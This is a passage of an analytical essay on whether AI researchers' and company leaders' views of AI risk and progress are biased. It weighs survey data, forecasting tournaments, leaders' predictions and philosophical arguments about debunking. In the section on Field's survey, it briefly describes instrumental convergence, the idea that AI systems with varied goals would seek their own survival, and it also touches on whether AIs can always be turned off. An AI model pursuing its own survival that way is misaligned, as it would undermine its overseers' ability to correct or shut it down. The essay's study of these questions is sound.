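Self-importance and denial together could leave an insider with a fairly accurate view of AI's dangers and a greatly inflated view of its benefits. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard collected useful evidence on this in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, published in 2025. The response rate was 8%. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the three researchers grouped scientists and members of the public by how much risk and benefit each person saw in AI.

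The largest group of scientists, 40.9%, were "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of scientists and 4.4% of the public saw mainly benefits, while 9.5% of scientists and 25.3% of the public saw mainly risks. The rest saw middling or low levels of both.

With these groups combined, about 50% of scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks, but 62% of scientists and only 26% of the public saw high benefits. If the public's view is a fair benchmark, neither self-importance nor denial alone can explain this, because self-importance should have raised the scientists' view of the risks too, and denial should have lowered it. A combination of the two would fit, but so would a more ordinary explanation, that the public has heard about the risks of AI from the news and hasn't come across many of its uses.

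The UCL survey also shows that researchers who expect more powerful AI tend to be both more fearful and more eager. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't define the term, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Of those who agreed, 5% named extinction or the control of AI as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and less likely to name hype as their main worry (2% against 10%).

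A researcher who enjoys working on something momentous might well expect AGI, and so give higher estimates of both danger and benefit. But anyone who expects AGI for good reasons would also give higher estimates. A survey could test for ego more directly by asking researchers whether they expect AGI to come from their own line of research. If researchers in five rival lines each think theirs will probably lead to AGI first, most of them must be wrong, regardless of whether AGI is ever built.

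The July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), also combines the two. It begins with the hope of "a dramatically better future" and then warns that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. However, it was meant to attract signatures, so employees could sign it whichever outcome they thought more likely.

### How many researchers fear extinction

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Other answers were related to existential risk, including those about aligning and controlling AI (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety in general (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk itself, these categories cover at most 12%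 of respondents, and fewer if any answers were counted in more than one category.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly think of AI as a normal technology. They also argue that the variety of answers supports the idea behind the certainty trough, that people close to a technology are less sure about it. But people in a group can disagree with each other even if each of them is sure of their own opinion.

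The organisation AI Impacts got a more alarming result in October 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers who had published in leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 (about 14%) took part. Half of the participants gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

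The two results don't contradict each other. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 95% chance that it will flood elections with false information. She would say 5% if a survey asked for the probability of extinction, but she may well say misinformation if it asked for her greatest worry, because she expects to see it next year. Newspapers could use her answers to argue either that scientists fear extinction or that they don't.

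Several researchers criticised how AI Impacts conducted its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He said that many questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk, and that some required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey did not specify how human extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people were less likely to answer.

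Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied that it is worth knowing whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that each respondent answered two of four versions of a question about outcomes like extinction. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks one unlucky phrase produced the result, but it doesn't fully answer Dietterich. All four versions asked people to put a number on something they might otherwise have thought too unlikely or too vague to consider, and few people will write zero when asked for the probability of a catastrophe.

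The people who design surveys also have views on AI risk. AI Impacts has received money from funders who worry about existential risk, and critics told Scientific American that this may have influenced its questions. O'Donovan and colleagues, by contrast, describe existential risks as speculative and want policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public. Each team chose a form of question that gave an answer that suited it, though not necessarily on purpose. Asking the same people both questions would have been more useful than either survey.

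The low response rates could matter as much as the wording. If researchers who put the danger at 5% or more were twice as likely to reply to AI Impacts as their colleagues, they would make up half of the replies even if they were only a third of all researchers. The real distortion may be smaller, because the survey's title mentioned only progress in AI and gave worried researchers no special reason to reply. The bias could also run the other way if researchers who are enthusiastic about AI's progress were more likely to reply.

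The public seems to be more alarmed than the typical researcher. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. A person who puts the chance at 5% probably wouldn't call it "somewhat likely". The two groups answered different questions two years apart, and agreeing with an alarming statement in a poll takes less thought than giving a probability. Still, the poll is some evidence against the view that the fear of extinction comes mainly from AI researchers' vanity about their work, since most Americans share the fear and don't do that work. They may have picked it up from researchers in the news.

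### Calls to slow down in 2026

AI has advanced a good deal since those researchers answered. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The earlier surveys asked different questions, so the result can't show how many researchers have changed their minds.

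Researchers and the public may hold similar views on this subject. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

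If the denial hypothesis were true, we wouldn't expect researchers to want their own field to slow down. How strongly their support for a slowdown counts against the hypothesis depends on where they work. A university researcher who wants frontier AI to slow down is mainly asking other people to stop, and her own work might become more important if they did. The same answer from someone whose salary and shares depend on a frontier company would be better evidence that self-interest hasn't kept her from seeing the danger.

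An AI researcher may also want a slower pace without expecting disaster, because they see little harm in waiting. Many of the radiation scientists similarly wanted stricter standards than their own view of the danger required.

### Company researchers and academics

Comparing AI researchers with different employers removes at least some of the difference in expertise. In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. This fits the denial hypothesis and resembles what the surveys of toxicologists found. But O'Donovan and colleagues found that similar shares in every sector agreed that most people don't understand AI's potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

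*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a Responsible AI UK article on the UCL results, reports that the share of respondents who named existential risk as their main worry was about 3% in both industry and academia. If working for a company inflated or suppressed this fear, the figures would probably differ. However, the two effects could cancel out, and a single question about the greatest worry would miss smaller changes in concern.

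Company researchers were more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), and more likely to name job losses (9% against 7%). The hype result is hard to reconcile with the self-importance hypothesis, since someone who wants AI to be momentous would be unlikely to worry most about exaggeration. Perhaps people inside companies see more of the gap between what salespeople promise and what the product does. Some may also fear for their own jobs if investors are disappointed. But only about one in 14 company researchers named hype, so the result is little evidence about the rest.

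Almost no company researchers named environmental damage, compared with 2% of those at universities and research organisations. An employer might prefer its staff not to dwell on that kind of harm, but the numbers are tiny.

Training data is a better test of self-interest, because companies save money if they can use other people's writing and pictures without asking. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 practitioners, made up of academics and industry professionals, and 212 members of the public in 2025, mostly in Europe. Among practitioners, 31% favoured letting companies train AI on public data without copyright holders' explicit consent, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest a possible conflict of interest, since practitioners could develop products faster and earn more if they didn't need consent.

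The UCL figures make that explanation less convincing. Among researchers, 47% of those in academic roles and 43% of those in industry chose explicit permission, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a separate survey, 37% of the British public chose it and a quarter said they didn't know. Excluding the people who didn't know, the public figure is 49%, about the same as for academic researchers.

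About a quarter of the UCL researchers would let companies use anything publicly available, close to Loakman and Lin's 31%. The two surveys' results therefore differ mainly on the public's views. Loakman and Lin recruited their respondents through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people exchange survey answers. Of the members of the public who responded, 74% felt strongly that AI can't be creative, so they may have been unusually hostile to AI. Comparing insiders only with this group would greatly overstate the gap between insiders and the public.

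These surveys provide little information about the companies at the centre of the dispute. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven researchers at frontier AI companies and four who had left such companies. The interviews covered AI that can do AI research and the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps building better AI at an increasing pace. Researchers from the frontier companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did.

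Twenty of the 25 people named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only 14 of the 25 had never worked at a frontier company, so at least six of those 20 had. Because these companies are trying to automate AI research, it is hard to say those six were in denial about the industry's dangers.

Field and colleagues chose interviewees who were likely to have thought about the subject. Seven had written papers on it or on closely related topics, eight came from relevant workshops, and ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. The researchers invited another 157 people, who did not take part. The interviews are useful for learning what reasons people give, but they are poor evidence of how common those reasons are. Interviewees also said that a culture of boasting about capabilities was one pressure that might stop companies from keeping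 their best systems secret. That supports the critics' description of how the industry behaves, though a company can boast without its researchers misjudging the risk.

### Safety researchers and everyone else

The largest differences of opinion are between people who work on safety and people who don't. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and Field compared the average ratings by type of job.

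| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

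Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, or about ten people. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, so perhaps only seven answered these statements. Most of them came from one Cambridge fellowship in AI safety that Field was affiliated with. People who think the danger is overstated seldom apply for such a fellowship, so selection must explain much of the 1.7-point gap between safety researchers and academics on the first statement. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even with seven people, but researchers from a different fellowship might have had a different average.

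Academics and industry staff differed much less. Industry staff were slightly more inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, as the denial hypothesis predicts, but also slightly less inclined to call safety work a waste of time. The sample included perhaps 14 people from industry, so both differences could easily be due to chance.

People who consider a danger overstated may still take it seriously. Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A researcher who thinks the true chance of catastrophe is 2%, and hears others say 20%, could consistently agree with both.

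Field found that the least worried people were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Among respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival. He concludes that the AI safety field should explain its basic concepts better. That may help, but worried people also have more reason to read about such ideas. Safety researchers were also slightly less familiar than others with some technical ideas from ordinary machine learning, so each group could say that the other lacked relevant knowledge.

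Respondents' beliefs also tended to suit their preferences. Those who wanted AGI soon leaned towards agreeing that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI (3.4 on average), while those who never wanted it disagreed (1.8). Motivated reasoning could explain this, since the belief is convenient for people who want AGI. But people who hold the belief for good reasons would also have less reason to prevent AGI.

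### Who should deal with the risks

When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most about AI, nearly a quarter of the answers concerned what users might do with it out of malice, carelessness or blind trust. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that this way of talking treats the technology and its makers as neutral. It somewhat resembles the own-project exemption, applied to a whole profession. Yet two-thirds of the same researchers would hold the makers of AI systems accountable for what those systems do.

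For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who worked on products that use AI agents, meaning AI that carries out tasks with limited supervision. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their own product and explained the order. All of them had already worked on reducing such risks, so they were probably more attentive to them than the average developer.

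They prioritised risks that could make the agent do its job badly, cause failures for customers, put users off or break regulations. They paid less attention to wider harms such as lost jobs and invasions of privacy. Twenty-two of the 35 said that safeguards added to engineering costs, and 12 said the safeguards made the agent perform worse. Ten said safeguards competed with business priorities, and nine said they didn't have enough time.

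A developer can judge a risk correctly and still not address it because her manager wants a new feature by Friday. Employees of a frontier AI company may be in the same position if they fear superintelligence but expect a competitor to move faster. Surveys that measure only beliefs would miss this problem.

Some answers are closer to denial. Developers gave a risk lower priority if they trusted the system they had built, and one was less concerned about a certain kind of error because his team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore". But developers sometimes moved a risk up their list because they didn't understand how to fix it. People protecting themselves from unpleasant thoughts would be more likely to move it down.

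Fifteen developers said they had limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or fell outside their role. "I'm the tech guy," one said, leaving regulatory concerns to the organisation. Another thought the office worker using the tool was to blame if it failed. This could be the own-project exemption on the scale of a single team, where each person believes their own part is fine and the danger comes from somewhere else. But the developers could also be right, because people who build an agent out of other people's software often can't repair that software themselves.

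The first author conducted the interviews while working at IBM, and three IBM employees analysed the transcripts, though they discussed the results with colleagues outside the company. Developers may therefore have been reluctant to criticise their employer, so the reasons they did give for neglecting risks are fairly credible. But these were ordinary business risks, and a developer who neglects privacy in a customer-service product may think differently about human extinction.

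### One gap with three possible causes

Each of the clearest differences in these surveys has at least three plausible causes. People may believe what suits them, they may know something others don't, or they may have held their views before they chose the job.

| Difference | If motive explains it | If knowledge explains it | If selection explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers expect more benefit than the public | They want their work to be worthwhile | They have seen more of what AI can do | People who like technology become AI researchers |
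| Company researchers more often say the public worries too much | Public worry threatens their income | They know how companies test and use AI | Worried researchers stay at universities |
| Frontier company staff take explosive growth more seriously than academics | They want to be part of something momentous | They work with systems that outsiders can't see | People who expect explosive growth apply to these companies |
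| Safety researchers are far more worried than other researchers | Their standing depends on the danger | They have studied the arguments for longer | Worried people go into safety research |

Selection is the best explanation for the last difference on present evidence, because Field recruited most of his safety researchers from a programme that only people interested in the danger would join. For the other three, the surveys give no good reason to prefer one cause to another. The causes can also work together. A person may join a company because she is hopeful, learn things there that make her more hopeful, and then stop looking for reasons to doubt.

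Asking people how long they have worked at a company is not enough to separate these causes. The effect of pay and pride should grow with time, but resignations can produce the same pattern. Suppose a company hires 100 researchers, of whom 30 are worried about AI. Over the next three years, 15 of the worried researchers and seven of the other 70 resign. Of the 78 who remain, 15 are worried, or 19%. A survey would then find that 30% of new recruits are worried but only 19% of long-serving staff, and shares and a comfortable position would appear to have reduced people's fears, even though nobody had changed their mind. The survey would also have to include former staff such as Coxon and Benton, who left because of the danger and would no longer be on the company's mailing list.

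## How past claims by AI insiders compare with what happened

AI researchers expect more from their technology than the public does, but we can only tell whether they expect too much by comparing their forecasts with what happened. If ego inflates their view of AI, they should repeatedly predict machines that arrive late or not at all. Insiders have been giving dates for their predictions since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed.

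### Forecasts from the field's first decades

Some of AI's founders overestimated how fast the field would progress, as the self-importance hypothesis predicts. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Computers have since done both, but decades late. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

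People remember such forecasts because they failed, so famous examples can't show how often insiders were wrong. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 23 predictions made between 1950 and 2025, but it includes only failures. In most of them, the forecaster expected too much too soon, though the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, expected too little.

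Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, examined 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. The dates were often fifty years apart. About a third (34 of 95) were 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

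A predicted date about twenty years away would suit a vain researcher because it is close enough to make her work seem important, but too distant for anyone to prove her wrong while she is still working. However, people with no idea when something will happen may also say twenty years.

Another version of the charge is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named this the Maes-Garreau law. If the law held, a 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 would put AI about 50 years away, and a 60-year-old about 20. Armstrong and Sotala were able to estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

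AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* compares forecasters' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. The law implies a strong negative correlation, but the actual correlation was −0.017, which is close to zero. AI Impacts counts this as evidence against wishful thinking strongly influencing AI forecasts. It is better evidence against one particular wish, that AI will arrive around the year the forecaster expects to die. A researcher who wants to feel important has no reason to prefer that year, because she needs AI to arrive during her career.

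Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, mistakenly, that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a spreadsheet column that recorded how people had justified their predictions. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently thought it showed who was an expert. (The lifetime test didn't depend on that column.) When Armstrong compared the groups again, 54% of predictions by people working specifically on AGI gave dates 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% by other AI researchers and 13% by people who were neither researchers nor futurists. He warned that the data were very sparse.

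Müller and Bostrom's 2016 survey, available as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), found a similar difference. The median respondent from a group interested in AGI saw an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, compared with 2050 for the median respondent among leading AI authors. People whose work aims at AGI may expect it sooner because that belief makes the work more exciting. But few people would choose that career if they thought AGI was a century away, so selection could produce the same gap.

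### How researchers' dates have moved

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes in its review of successive surveys that AI researchers have mostly moved their forecast dates earlier. If they habitually exaggerated, they should have had to keep postponing them. Researchers surveyed in 2016 saw an even chance of AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, while those surveyed in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) put the date at 2034.

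The largest shift in researchers' forecasts came between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the year by which researchers saw an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. On a similar question about machines that could do every *occupation*, the forecast moved from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023.

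Researchers expected machines to master every task about 70 years before every occupation, which is odd because occupations consist of tasks. Their answers also depended on the format of the question. Researchers asked for the year matching a given probability put the 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. So 2047 is not a very meaningful date in itself. But AI Impacts used both formats in both years, so the wording can't easily explain why the dates moved.

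OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and researchers may have been too impressed by it. When Grace and colleagues asked about 32 specific tasks in both surveys, the predicted dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

In mathematics, however, even the revised forecasts were far too slow. In 2023 researchers gave AI an even chance of proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. In November mathematicians had a proof, made with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a Millennium Prize problem. Armstrong and Sotala had used the hypothesis in 2012 as an example of a problem whose solution date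 nobody could predict.

People who in 2023 gave an even chance of success by 2050 presumably didn't think success by 2026 was at all likely, though their forecast left some chance of it.

Pride may even have made AI researchers too cautious in their forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked them to name one of the last occupations that machines could fully take over. More answers fell under computing and mathematics than under any other category, with the sciences second. The researchers also gave a 50% chance that AI could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper within 19 years. Someone who believes her own job takes rare talent will expect it to be hard to automate. A more innocent explanation is that someone may have to keep working on AI until all the other jobs have been automated.

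### Experts and generalists in the 2022 tournament

Forecasters without a career in AI are a useful comparison. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on particular threats to humanity, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument.

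By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI achieved.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
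| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts underestimated it less. If ego raised the experts' expectations, it made their forecasts more accurate. However, all four results depended on language models improving faster than expected, so they aren't four separate successes for the experts.

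Another possible reason for the experts' advantage on AI is that specialists tend to have high hopes for the technologies they study, and AI happened to advance quickly. On the tournament's climate questions, experts again expected more progress than superforecasters did, but this made them less accurate. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

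Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Expertise helped on these AI questions, but the tournament provides little evidence that experts are better forecasters in general.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the institute began a three-year study called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It surveys more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from industry, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Because it questions the same people repeatedly, it can show whether individuals have changed their minds, which the AI Impacts surveys couldn't do when they recruited new respondents.

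For *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what percentage of their panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The average expert answered 23%, which the report first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" may think rapid progress very unlikely. The institute revised the report after readers pointed this out.

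The panel has since raised its forecasts of AI's effect. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), members rated AI's effect by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

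Superforecasters now expect more from AI than the experts do on some questions. The survey asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters were also more likely than experts to expect AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years (70% compared with 58%). They don't need AI to be momentous to feel that their careers matter, so their answers are evidence that people can have high expectations of AI without that motive.

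The panel's short-term forecasts may again prove too low. When the survey began on 20 April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took a human expert about 1.5 hours. Experts predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

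The experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming that most of the panel ever agrees it has arrived. They thought there was an 80% chance of such agreement by 2100. Nobody can say yet whether 2050 is too early or too late.

### Company leaders' predictions

The Forecasting Research Institute found that company leaders expected much faster AI progress than its experts or the public did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions about AI, had graded five predictions by September 2026. The one that had come true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, which Google DeepMind's system did in 2025 by scoring 35 points out of 42.

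The site counted the other four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years.
- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

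The success rate of one in five is less damning than it sounds because the site chooses the loudest predictions. Another six predictions were still open, and the site considered three of them on track. Altman also hedged by writing that agents "may" join the workforce. Amodei's 2024 remark about AI outdoing Nobel Prize winners as early as 2026 is similarly hard to grade, though the mathematical results make at least part of it look much less fanciful.

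Hinton, Amodei and Altman were partly predicting what hospitals and companies would do with AI, whereas a laboratory can enter a mathematics competition whenever its system is ready. People who build AI know a lot about what it can do, but not necessarily how a radiologist spends her day or how slowly a bank changes its software. Some leaders' predictions were also too early but not entirely wrong. By October 2026, according to Decrypt, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code.

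The leaders tended to predict short-term advances too early, while the researchers' long-term forecasts about mathematics were decades too late. The self-importance hypothesis therefore fits the leaders better than the researchers. But leaders also have investors to impress, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suggestion that some of the grandest claims are made "with at least one eye on marketing".

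### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its progress

Companies don't always describe their own work as momentous. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. AI had automated parts of the work, but Decrypt reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Decrypt also reported that the company's internal measure of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

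A company that wanted to believe it had started an intelligence explosion would be unlikely to have written this. But the finding was also convenient for a safety report, because AI that greatly accelerated its own development would call for stricter precautions.

The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could help a lot with this work without speeding up the whole process, if the scientists still had to wait for computing power or for experiments to finish. The pace may also have changed since the report. Or Kavukcuoglu may have overestimated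 how much AI was helping his scientists, as the developers in METR's first experiment did with their own work.

### What accuracy about progress says about danger

A good record of predicting AI's progress supports only part of an argument about extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher sees a 40% chance of AI far more capable than people by 2040, and a 10% chance that such AI would kill everyone. Her estimate of the overall risk is therefore 4%. If AI advances so quickly that she raises the first number to 80%, her estimate doubles to 8%. But she can't use benchmark scores to determine whether the second number should have been 0.1% or 50%, and she and her critics are likely to disagree most about that number.

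Progress that is faster than forecast does weaken one objection to insiders' warnings, that powerful AI is generations away. It may also affect the second number, because faster progress leaves less time to develop safeguards, though capable AI could also help develop them.

In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was. This result covers only 38 questions, few of them about AI, so it can't show that accuracy is irrelevant. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, raises a similar doubt about AI forecasters. They now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but nobody knows how well that skill carries over to unusual ones.

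Waiting won't do much to show whose estimate of the risk is right either. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and an observer thinks each equally likely to be right. The first person is giving survival a 90% chance and the second 99%. If humanity survives the decade, the observer should lower the chance that the first was right only from 50% to about 48%.

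Some warnings about smaller dangers will produce a track record. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked its panel about a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population, and also about financial losses from cybercrime and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. If people consistently overestimate the cybercrime losses, others will have some reason to doubt their larger fears. But cybercrime has a long history, so a person could predict it very well and still have no special insight into superintelligence.

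None of these records shows whether insiders judge their own importance correctly. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within days of each other that their systems had reached gold-medal standard on the Olympiad problems. A researcher at either company could have predicted this result correctly and still been wrong to believe that it depended on her company, because the other company would have achieved it that month anyway.

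## How much to discount a risk estimate from someone with a stake in it

A good record of forecasting AI's progress doesn't show that someone is right about extinction, so people who hear an insider's estimate still have to decide how far to trust it. Some critics don't trust it at all, and they usually rely on an argument like this:

1. AI insiders have a motive to believe that AI is extremely dangerous.
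2. That motive, rather than evidence, explains why they believe it.
3. So their belief is no evidence that AI is extremely dangerous.

Yampolskiy's complaint about researchers who dismiss the danger has the same form, with "safe" in place of "extremely dangerous". Philosophers call this kind of reasoning debunking. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, studies a milder version, in which the premise is that a person is biased about a question and the conclusion is that we have reason to put less confidence in what they report. He thinks the conclusion follows easily enough, but that it is hard to find a good reason to accept the premise.

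### From a motive to a bias

Ballantyne rejects the easiest way to conclude that an opponent is biased, which is to start from one's own opinion. A critic might reason, for example, that AI isn't dangerous and that Hubinger is clever and well informed, so only bias can explain his mistake. Ballantyne's objection is that anyone could dismiss any opponent this way, including one who knew far more than they did.

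Inferring bias is more reasonable when someone has seen overwhelming evidence and still rejects what it shows. Ballantyne borrows the example of the Flat Earth Society, some of whose members are clever and have seen the photographs from space. Nobody has evidence that strong for or against extinction by AI.

Critics can also point to something known to bias people. Suppose you are at a school music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, then you learn he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion without assuming that yours is right. But if he is also a professional contest judge who has trained himself to set such loyalties aside, being Aksel's father is no longer enough to show that he is biased.

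A critic of AI insiders therefore needs to know that a stake like theirs distorts this kind of judgement, that the particular insider has that stake, and that nothing offsets its effect. In the debating experiments, 15 minutes of preparation shifted people's factual beliefs, which gives some support to the first claim, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment on AI developers' beliefs about extinction. It is easy to establish that an insider owns shares, but hard to establish that they are vain. Critics seldom investigate whether anything offsets the stake. Hubinger, for example, worried about AI for years before anyone got rich from language models, and Ballantyne thinks people rarely look for such facts about those they disagree with.

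People also tend to attribute others' actions to their character and overlook their circumstances. In Ballantyne's example, we see a cyclist crash and assume he is reckless, when he may be a good rider who was late for an appointment. Someone who hears an engineer warn about AI may similarly conclude she is self-important, when she is reacting to an alarming test result she has just read.

### When the cause of a belief casts doubt on it

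The second premise contrasts motive with evidence, but the same fact can both explain a belief and justify it. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it.

"She only believes that because she works at an AI company" is ambiguous. It could mean that the engineer's salary and status have distorted her judgement, that her job has let her see what unreleased systems can do, or both. Suppose she joined the company out of a vain wish to do something important, and then saw test results that would have frightened anybody. If she had been less vain, she would have taken another job, never seen the results, and not formed her belief, but the results are still good evidence.

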